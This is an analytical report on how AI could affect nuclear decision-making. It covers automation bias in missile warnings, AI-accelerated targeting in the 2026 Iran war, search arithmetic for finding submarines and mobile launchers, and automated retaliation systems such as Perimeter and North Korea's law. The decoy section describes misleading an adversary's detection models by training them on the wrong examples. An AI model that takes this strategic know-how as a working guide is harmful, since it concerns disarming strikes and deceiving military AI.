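SIPRI uses Petrov as evidence that human judgement matters, and argues that AI cannot yet exercise doubt as he did. The case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but it is weaker evidence about how often this would happen, since another officer might have passed the warning on. Programmers could have programmed a machine to treat five missiles as an unlikely first strike, but they could not have listed in advance every odd feature that might make an alarm suspicious.

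### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Militaries had this problem long before modern AI. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. SIPRI argues that machine learning makes such errors harder to catch, because operators often cannot see how the program produced its output. Even operators who understand the program may have too little time to check the output, or too much data to examine.

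An officer who reviews a machine's warnings works like a second sensor. Suppose the officer rejects nine in ten false alarms and hardly any real ones. In peacetime, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent once the officer has accepted it. If the officer accepts every alarm, the chance stays at 1 percent, although a human is still formally in the loop. This review might even make things worse, because the president would think that two separate judgements agreed.

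The Federation of American Scientists reports that people have followed machine instructions even when they could see obvious reasons not to. Skills may also fade as staff rely on AI, which would be especially dangerous if an attack disabled it. Some workshop participants expected AI to reduce bias by giving leaders a more balanced account of the facts. For example, it might remind a frightened president that most alarms have been false. Whether the president acted on this reminder would depend on how well he understood the program and whether his staff had tested it in exercises.

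Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help cause a nuclear war without seizing control. It could speed up escalation, flood leaders with information and amplify their mental blind spots.

The software that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested could give a president too much information. If it refreshed its picture every five seconds, it would produce 240 versions in 20 minutes, more than any president could follow. Another program or a tired officer would probably have to summarise them, and the summary might leave out that one radar had detected nothing, or mention it only in the last line.

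Reducing the information to one clear picture also risks making leaders overconfident. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) lists the illusion of validity among the biases that affect leaders. This is the tendency to trust a judgement too much because the evidence fits together neatly. A program that shows dispersed missiles, intruders and heat signatures on one map might make them look like parts of a single plan, even if they have separate causes. A useful display would therefore show which sensors disagree and what else could explain the readings.

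These dangers apply most to programs that recommend an action. SIPRI separates software that describes a situation from software that predicts events or proposes a response, but warns that the wording or layout of even a description can push a leader towards escalation. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may bias leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. Evidence about what language models recommend in nuclear crises is mixed. A program built to find targets and propose strikes will also produce more strikes to consider, and may not be designed to look for reasons to wait.

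### The pace of the Iran war

In the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi writes that this greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average.

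The strike rate doesn't show how quickly people approved each target, since planners may have chosen many of them before the war. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each target, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working around the clock for a day. A large military could manage that, but if commanders wanted ten times as many targets in the same time without more analysts, each check could take only three minutes.

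On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi, who presents it as an example of people relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The cause is less certain than the death toll. Newsweek reports that American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

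If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst without AI might have made the same mistake. Speed could still have contributed by leaving less time for someone to notice that the building was now a school. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it did, but it does show that AI-assisted forces can strike very quickly and that nine months may not be long enough for the public to learn why a strike went wrong. A president deciding whether to believe a missile warning would have only minutes to judge whether the software was reliable.

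### When conventional war speeds up

AI could shorten the time for nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war, even if no state put AI into its nuclear command system. Suppose NATO and Russia are fighting, and 1 percent of the targets NATO strikes also serve Russia's nuclear forces. At 100 targets a day, NATO hits one such site daily, and diplomats have some time to explain that it was a mistake. At 1,000 a day, it hits ten on the first day. Russian commanders may then see what looks like a campaign against their nuclear forces before anyone in Washington has noticed the pattern.

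Each side would also feel pressure to match the other's speed. If Russian forces can find and attack a target in ten minutes, an American commander who needs an hour to approve a strike may lose the units he was trying to protect. Giving software more of the work is reasonable on the battlefield. But the same headquarters may pass reports to the president, and staff who are used to acting on the software's output within minutes may not slow down when a report concerns nuclear weapons.

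States might also overestimate how automated their rivals are. The Federation of American Scientists describes the fear that a government will assume its enemy has connected its warning sensors directly to its weapons. That government would then expect to have less time to explain an accident and might feel it had to act sooner.

New weapons also shorten the time for a decision. Hays notes that hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at very high speed, and missiles fired from within the region may give only minutes of warning. Some of them fly lower than ordinary long-range missiles, so ground radars detect them later. AI might help to track them, but that would only recover time lost to these weapons.

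### Buying time without AI

The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler ways to give a president more time, and Chambers and colleagues suggest several. Staff could prepare a handbook for a crisis with each nuclear-armed rival. Senior advisers could practise the conference call, so that they do not spend its first five minutes learning how it works. The government could also develop more non-nuclear responses and make sure advisers can join the call from wherever they are.

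These measures would save minutes, but a president who decided beforehand not to launch on warning would gain hours or even days, because he would no longer have to decide before the missiles hit. Chambers and colleagues reject a formal ban on prompt launch because it would remove an option in the most extreme cases and enemies would know it was gone. Making the decision privately would avoid part of this objection, but the president would still need to trust that his orders could reach the submarines after an attack. In the European crisis, another working channel to the submarines could therefore give the president more time than a faster warning program.

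## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

A president can wait for an attack to land only if enough nuclear weapons would survive it. Their survival depends partly on whether the enemy can find them. AI could make them easier to find because it can search far more satellite images, underwater recordings and intercepted signals than human analysts can. A state that found all of its rival's weapons could try to destroy them in a single attack, which strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike.

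The possibility matters to both sides in the European crisis. The president may worry that Russia has found his submarines, and an adviser may tell him that a new program has located every Russian mobile missile.

### Hiding, hardening and numbers

States protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them, hardening them (usually by putting missiles in concrete silos), and building so many that some should survive. Hardening has become less reliable because satellites can photograph silos and modern warheads land very close to their targets. If one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two independent warheads have a 96 percent chance. At those odds, an attacker who fired two at each of 300 silos would leave about 12 missiles intact.

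Submarines and mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, rely on hiding instead. Russia and China have both. The United States has submarines but no mobile launchers, and Britain has only submarines.

### Finding a submarine

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave.

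Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, uses search theory to explain why even a good sensor takes so long. Suppose a vessel needs time T to sweep an area once and always detects a submarine that comes within range. It would certainly find a stationary submarine by time T. A moving one may slip into water that the vessel has already searched, so the chance of finding it by time t is only:

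1 − e^(−t/T)

This is 63 percent after one sweep time, 95 percent after three, and 99 percent after about 4.6.

In an example with invented numbers, a vessel that detects submarines within 5 kilometres and moves at 10 kilometres an hour searches 100 square kilometres an hour. In a patrol area of 1 million square kilometres, it would need almost three and a half years to have a 95 percent chance of finding one submarine. Fifty such vessels would need 25 days. But American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and in an area of 30 million square kilometres, the fifty vessels would need about two years for the same chance.

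If AI doubled the detection range by picking out fainter sounds, it would halve these times. But a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. A detector that checks for submarines a million times an hour, with one false alarm per 100,000 checks, produces ten false alarms every hour. Software that joins separate detections into tracks will then produce false tracks too. Stefanick cites research showing that above a certain density of false alarms, such software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI may not overcome that limit.

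An attacker could avoid having to search the ocean for submarines by following each one from port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow exits to reach the open ocean. An American admiral later recalled that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is the best evidence that missile submarines are not automatically safe. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage, because Russian submarines are now much quieter. Underwater drones can't easily take over this work from American submarines, since most lack the endurance and may reveal themselves when they communicate.

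Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home. Suppose an American submarine there has a 1 percent chance each day of finding its target and a 4 percent chance of running into a defender's sensor. The defender would then find the American submarine first about 80 percent of the time. AI that improves sonar would also improve the defender's sensors.

China is trying to build a network of sensors from the seabed to space and use AI to merge their data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) describes this "Transparent Ocean" project as still in development. He considers it a growing threat to American submarines, but thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult. The threat is greatest in waters near China, but American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres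 away.

According to some Chinese articles cited by Asia Times, such a system would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Even if this were true, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, assuming each one's survival was independent of the others'.

Researchers disagree about whether submarines will stay hard to find in the long run. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that countering future detection methods might be impossible. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which may make submarines harder to find.

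Past warnings are also a reason for caution. According to Defense One (2020), American government auditors in 1993 criticised "unsubstantiated allegations" about coming Soviet breakthroughs in finding submarines. Supporters of land-based missiles had often used these allegations to argue for those missiles. This doesn't show that today's warnings are wrong, but Stefanick and Sanchez give physical reasons to doubt them.

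### Finding a mobile launcher

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine, but it can drive away between the sighting and the strike. Crews hide launchers under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. In Russia, forests often provide cover and, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, also reduce the effects of a nuclear explosion.

AI is better suited to this search. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. But in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Winter-Levy said that finding launchers was in many ways a proven use of AI. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. States also parade their launchers in public, and pictures of them can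 be used to train a program to recognise them. Such a program could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

The table shows why the area matters. It assumes that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction and that a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The warhead counts are minimums because they exclude overlap between explosions.

| Minutes from last sighting to impact | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed |
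|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 km² | 2 |
| 10 | 140 km² | 5 |
| 30 | 1,260 km² | 45 |
| 60 | 5,030 km² | 178 |

Destroying 100 moving launchers with missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive would require at least 4,500 warheads, more than twice as many as the United States has deployed. If AI could rule out 90 percent of the area where the launchers might be, perhaps because they have to stay near roads, about 500 warheads would be enough. The attacker could also fire from submarines closer to the target, or update the missiles' aim in flight if satellites kept the launchers in view.

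Keeping mobile launchers in view is difficult. A research proposal on the Stanton Foundation's website argues that earlier studies played down regular gaps of tens of minutes in satellite coverage, during which a launcher could move tens of kilometres unseen. MacDonald concludes in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. In an older study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li doubted that American radar satellites could track China's launchers continuously, but thought the American arsenal was so large that some of the launchers might not survive anyway.

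### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Even a very accurate attack would probably miss something. If an attack destroys each launcher independently with probability p, the chance that none of n launchers survives is pⁿ. For 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
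| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker who raised his chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 percent would cut the expected number of surviving launchers by four-fifths, but at least one would probably remain. He would also have to destroy any submarines at sea. If there were four and he had a 90 percent chance of destroying each, he would have a 66 percent chance of destroying all four. Even if his chance against each launcher rose to 99.9 percent, his chance of destroying every launcher and all four submarines would be only about 59 percent.

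In reality, failures would not be independent. Cloud might hide many launchers at once, a leak might warn all the crews, and one error in a detection program could affect every target. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the program works as expected, in which case the attack has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and a 10 percent chance that the enemy has learned to deceive the program, in which case the attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, each launcher still has about a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, as in the table's first row, but the chance that none survives is 81 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

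Linked failures therefore make complete success much more likely than the simple formula suggests. They also make failure much worse, since about 50 launchers would survive if the enemy had deceived the program. An adviser could truthfully tell the president that the strike would probably destroy the enemy's entire mobile force, but there would still be a 10 percent chance that half of it survived. No test could show whether the program had been deceived, because the president cannot rehearse an attack on all of the enemy's real weapons.

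### How many survivors would deter an attack?

NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. In the earlier example, a chance of retaliation of about 9 percent was enough to deter Moscow. If an attacker has a 0.999 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance that at least one survives is 9.5 percent. That would be just enough if a surviving crew were certain to receive its orders and fire.

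The required number is higher if the attacker is willing to lose a city. If he values success at 10 and retaliation by one launcher at only −20, he should attack unless the chance of retaliation exceeds 33 percent. One surviving submarine could do far more damage than that launcher, since Winter-Levy says it could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Winter-Levy describes two views of a first strike that only partly succeeds. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would make little difference, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed the other view, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. That difference is real, and expecting less retaliation lowers Ellsberg's threshold for striking first, so AI could be dangerous long before it made a perfect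 strike possible.

### Lieber, Press and the case for rapid AI progress

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In 2006, as American University recounts, they warned that mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending. Their *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) says technology has "dramatically" improved counterforce attacks. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber attributes this to accurate weapons, which have made hardening less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing, which has made forces harder to conceal.

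Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, extends the argument to a world of rapid AI progress. He imagines a scenario in the mid-2030s in which either the United States or China is well ahead in AI and can automate most military research and design. The leader might then build satellites, guidance systems and interceptors so cheaply and quickly that its rival could not adapt. Pimpale estimates that the leader might be able to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

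His most plausible scenario is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in known garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, but he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order retaliation.

Missile defence would have to stop any weapons that survived the first strike. Pimpale says the United States has only 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming independent failures. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based ones.

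His timetable for software may be too slow. He expects AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but models in late 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This reasoning doesn't extend to satellites and interceptors, which have to be manufactured and launched.

The plan also has a political weakness, because a disarming strike would be easiest in peacetime, when a leader has the least reason to expect an enemy attack. It would then be a preventive attack on a country that was doing nothing unusual. In the European crisis, where fear of attack is much greater, Russia has already dispersed its launchers.

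### Decoys, jamming and deceived models

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main reply is that the defender will take countermeasures, often without needing AI as good as the attacker's. Launcher crews can put netting over roads and drive faster. The defender can also build decoy vehicles. An attacker who can't tell 100 real launchers from 400 decoys needs five times as many warheads. Submarines can play recordings of other submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and jammers can interfere with sensors and communications.

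A state could also make an attacker's detection models less reliable, for example by displaying launchers in one form at parades and disguising them differently in the field, so that the attacker trains its models on the wrong examples. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could help militaries plan such deceptions. Stefanick expects generative AI to improve underwater decoys but not transform them, because it is already fairly easy to make a decoy play a recording.

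Missile defence has similar problems. Decoy warheads usually cost less than interceptors, and missiles may come from unexpected directions. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale accepts that defenders can build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, but thinks an attacker with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next. The disagreement is largely about speed, since Winter-Levy agrees that there could be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than states adapted. He adds that a rival would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit or an ocean full of new sensors and have years to respond, but might not notice a program that suddenly found more in satellite images the United States was already collecting.

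Such an invisible improvement seems more likely to endanger mobile launchers than submarines. A program can find a truck that analysts overlooked in a photograph, but it has no data to search if a submarine's sound never reached a sensor. The sceptics have the better case about a state whose submarines stay hidden at sea. A state that relies on a few dozen mobile launchers has much more reason to worry, especially if it keeps them in garrisons.

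### When a state fears being disarmed

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if no such strike would work. A state can't inspect its rival's detection programs, so it has to guess how much they can find. American and Chinese experts already worry, though about different weapons. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which recommends mobile land-based missiles in case new technology exposes American submarines. Chinese experts fear that AI will help the United States track mobile missiles.

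China has also built many more silos, which the United States sees as a sign that China may be moving towards launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese officer, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. India now seals some missiles in canisters, which lets crews keep the warheads attached. Su and colleagues note that AI has no direct link to these early-warning and launch efforts so far, but fear of AI-assisted tracking would give governments another reason to pursue them.

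These responses protect the ability to retaliate, but they also make accidents and false alarms more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and crews that use their radios less are harder to stop if someone makes a mistake.

### Confidence and dangerous uses of AI

Horowitz concludes from this, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A confident state gains little from responding faster, so it can wait for AI to become reliable. A state may accept an unreliable system if it thinks it would otherwise lose its weapons.

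He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when automation bias is strongest. After some failures, people may trust the technology too little and ignore a good program that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should better match how well the technology actually works.

Better tracking of mobile launchers threatens small arsenals more than large ones. Suppose it raises an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 70 to 95 percent, and each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. The chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 100 rises from almost zero to 0.6 percent, while for an arsenal of 20 it rises from 0.08 percent to 36 percent. The state with the smaller arsenal has then lost much of its protection, while the larger one can still improve its decoys and wait, particularly if it also has submarines at sea.

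Pakistan is one of Horowitz's examples of a state that might be tempted by automation. In May 2025 an Indian missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A government with so little time could easily want AI to make that judgement, but automation would be a poor remedy if the AI had to rely on the same ambiguous radar data. Moving launchers more often or hiding some weapons at sea would reduce the arsenal's vulnerability more directly.

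The rule has exceptions. The United States is confident in its submarines but still keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning. Russia has a huge arsenal but has still been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear forces. This is plausible, but it means confidence in retaliation is only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter. Its leaders worried less about losing every missile than about being dead or cut off when someone had to order a launch.

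## Would automatic retaliation be more credible?

A leader who fears that an attack will kill him or cut him off can arrange for retaliation to go ahead without him. An automated retaliation system launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, once certain conditions hold, without a new decision from the leader. The Soviet Union built such a system, North Korean law calls for something like one, and two American writers have proposed one for the United States. Advisers might also suggest one to the president in the European crisis, since he may be unable to send the order himself.

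### What automation adds to a threat

One argument for automation is that a leader may decide not to retaliate. Once an attack has happened, retaliating may achieve nothing, so an enemy might gamble that the leader would hold back. A computer would not weigh whether retaliation was worthwhile unless someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash. Leaders can also commit themselves through public threats or high alert levels, but a person must still decide to launch.

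The other argument is that automation removes the gain from killing the leader. In the earlier example, Moscow should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 9 percent. Suppose the president is 80 percent likely to retaliate if he can, but a surprise attack is 95 percent likely to kill or cut off everyone who can give the order. The chance of retaliation is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, and Moscow should attack. An automatic backup that worked only half the time would raise the chance of retaliation to more than 50 percent.

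The leader's hesitation matters much less in this example. If Moscow could not kill or isolate him, an 80 percent chance of retaliation would be far more than enough to deter it, and a machine that was certain to fire would add nothing. Removing his hesitation helps mainly with threats that few people expect a human to carry out, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a small country.

Both arguments depend on what the enemy knows and can do:

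- **The enemy must know about the system.** In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it, so it deters nobody.
- **The enemy must believe that it is switched on.** Leaders dislike giving up control over such a decision, so a rival may suspect a bluff.
- **The enemy must be unable to disable it.** Otherwise it is one more target to hit before the main attack.

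These conditions are hard to meet together. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state is very unlikely to show a rival its launch system's code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. The owner of a cyber exploit has the same problem.

The enemy doesn't have to be certain that the backup exists, though. In the example above, Moscow should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that it does. A bluff might therefore be enough, and it would carry no risk of a mistaken launch. But a government caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

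### Perimeter

The Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the Soviet leadership.
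4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The order then had to reach the missiles even if ordinary communications failed. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, an APLN commentary, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu says that Perimeter used a converted intercontinental missile to send a firing order to all surviving land-based and submarine missiles. Lee says this converted missile launched automatically, which seems to leave the officer in the bunker with nothing to decide.

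If Schwartz and Horowitz are right about the officer, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a human. This removed much of the gain from killing the leadership, but an enemy could still have bet that the officer, rather than the leaders, would hesitate.

The two checks also gave some protection against mistakes. A false missile warning like the one in 1983 would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because the system had to detect an explosion. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false explosion reading and a 1 in 100 chance that the link to the leadership fails. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. Even then, the officer might realise that nothing had happened.

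Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. A system the Americans didn't know about could hardly deter them. It may still have helped reassure Soviet leaders, which Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later said was part of its purpose. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching on it. This is probably the most attractive argument for automation, because it doesn't require convincing an enemy of anything. But the leader would need good reason to trust the system, and nobody could fully test it.

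### Pre-delegation

Pre-delegation gives launch authority to people in advance, rather than to a machine. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

Pre-delegation can deter even if no single commander is very likely to fire. Suppose five commanders are authorized to retaliate after the leader's death, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. But by the same calculation, if each commander has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake during the crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5 percent.

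A commander can notice something odd that no programmer anticipated and ask a colleague about it. But he may have worse information than the leader, as Davis warned. He also needs any codes the weapons require, so delegating authority weakens the locks that stop unauthorised use.

The danger of pre-delegation depends partly on how long the commander can wait. The president could allow submarine captains to fire only after three days without contact from home, and only if several independent sources, such as foreign radio broadcasts, had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States. Three days would give engineers time to restore contact, and the submarines would probably survive that long. The same rule would be useless for missiles in silos, which could be destroyed before the three days were up. Pre-delegation is therefore much safer for a state with hidden submarines, though such a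 state also needs it less.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea has written automatic nuclear retaliation into law. Article 3 of its nuclear law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack places their command system "in danger", following an "operation plan decided in advance". *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) explains that the clause is aimed at South Korea and the United States, which have practised strikes on the North Korean leadership, as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response.

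"Automatically" could mean by machine or by a procedure that people follow. Lee thinks North Korea will try to build something like Perimeter in the long run, depending on its technology. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, expected a procedure instead, in which a senior party official, for example, might release the weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed.

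38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* compares five ways in which Kim could arrange for retaliation:

| Model | What happens if Kim is killed or cut off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order he prepared earlier | Very little flexibility |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Officers carry out a strike he has already ordered and choose the details | He may die before he gives the order |
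| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch under stated conditions | They may misjudge what has happened |
| Hybrid | Some units can launch short-range weapons, but he keeps control of long-range ones | The long-range weapons still depend on him |

The study describes the 2022 law as closest to the automatic model. Automatic retaliation suits Kim, who has replaced his senior generals at an exceptionally high rate and may not want to trust them with the decision. But a prepared order allows only one massive response, with no plan for what comes next. If Kim doubts that the order would get through in a war, he also has a reason to use his weapons early, which is the "use it or lose it" problem that automation is supposed to solve.

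The North Korean clause has a worryingly loose trigger. It applies when an attack endangers the command system, whereas Perimeter is usually described as waiting for a nuclear explosion. A conventional strike on a bunker could meet the North Korean condition, and perhaps a cyberattack could too. Lee notes that North Korea's early-warning system is weak, so whoever applied the clause might have little evidence of what had happened.

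North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. The previous text gave the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un's main state office, command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. Article 89 now gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). South Korea released a version of the revised text in May, and North Korea published its own in November, as Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*.

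Some reports in May made the change sound more dramatic. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* described the clause on automatic strikes as a revision, although its wording dates from 2022. Article 89 allows Kim to delegate authority but does not require him to. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably puts in writing plans that North Korea has had for years. The Institute for the Study of War considers it more significant because North Korea had not mentioned delegation before. It suggests that Kim may want dispersed launchers to remain useful after a strike on the leadership, which could cut them off from central command.

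The timing suggests Kim also had recent events in mind. In *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin links the change to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader on 28 February. These events may explain why North Korea put delegation into the constitution, but the 2022 law shows that it already feared such an attack.

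North Korea's threat to retaliate is fairly credible whether or not retaliation is automatic. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) cites estimates of 60 to 100 North Korean nuclear weapons. An American planner would have to be sure that killing Kim would stop every surviving crew from firing, and North Korea's law and constitution give good reasons to doubt that.

### The proposal for an American system

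In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own version of Dead Hand. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond. An attack might cripple the command system before the president could order retaliation, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would ensure retaliation even if the president had no time to decide.

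The worry about time is reasonable, but the American submarines would probably survive and could wait for an order. Someone with the authority to give that order would also have to survive and have a way to reach them. More command aircraft, better protection for the president's successors and additional communication channels would meet these needs without letting software decide whether to retaliate.

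*Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) responds to the proposal with research on automation bias. In one study, pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had not. An officer who was supposed to check an automated launch system might do the same and sincerely believe he had checked it.

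Engineers would also have trouble testing the AI. Nobody has data from a nuclear war, so they would have to train it on simulations and exercises, which reflect their designers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though Boeing had far more experience of aircraft in flight than anyone has of nuclear war.

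Using AI could even make the threat less clear. Perimeter followed fixed rules, so an enemy who knew them would also know what to avoid. A program that weighed hundreds of signals might be less likely to launch because of a single false reading, but its owners could not say exactly what would make it launch, so a rival might set it off by accident. Even specialists who welcome other nuclear uses of AI usually reject automatic retaliation. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz count among the relative optimists, think a human should always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

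### The survey of British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They surveyed more than 100 British Members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if its members intervene.

The researchers varied the threat at random. In one version, humans controlled the launch as usual. In another, a computer would attack automatically if Russian sensors and early-warning systems detected a NATO intervention. A further version made only an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Respondents then judged how likely Russia was to carry out its threat and whether Britain should give way.

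Compared with the human-controlled threat, automation had these effects:

- Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch if NATO intervened.
- MPs were 9 points more likely to support backing down.
- MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

The results for MPs look odd together, because threats normally work by being believed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs judged both threats about equally likely to be carried out, but were less sure of that judgement when a computer was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with one. That uncertainty may have persuaded some of them to give way.

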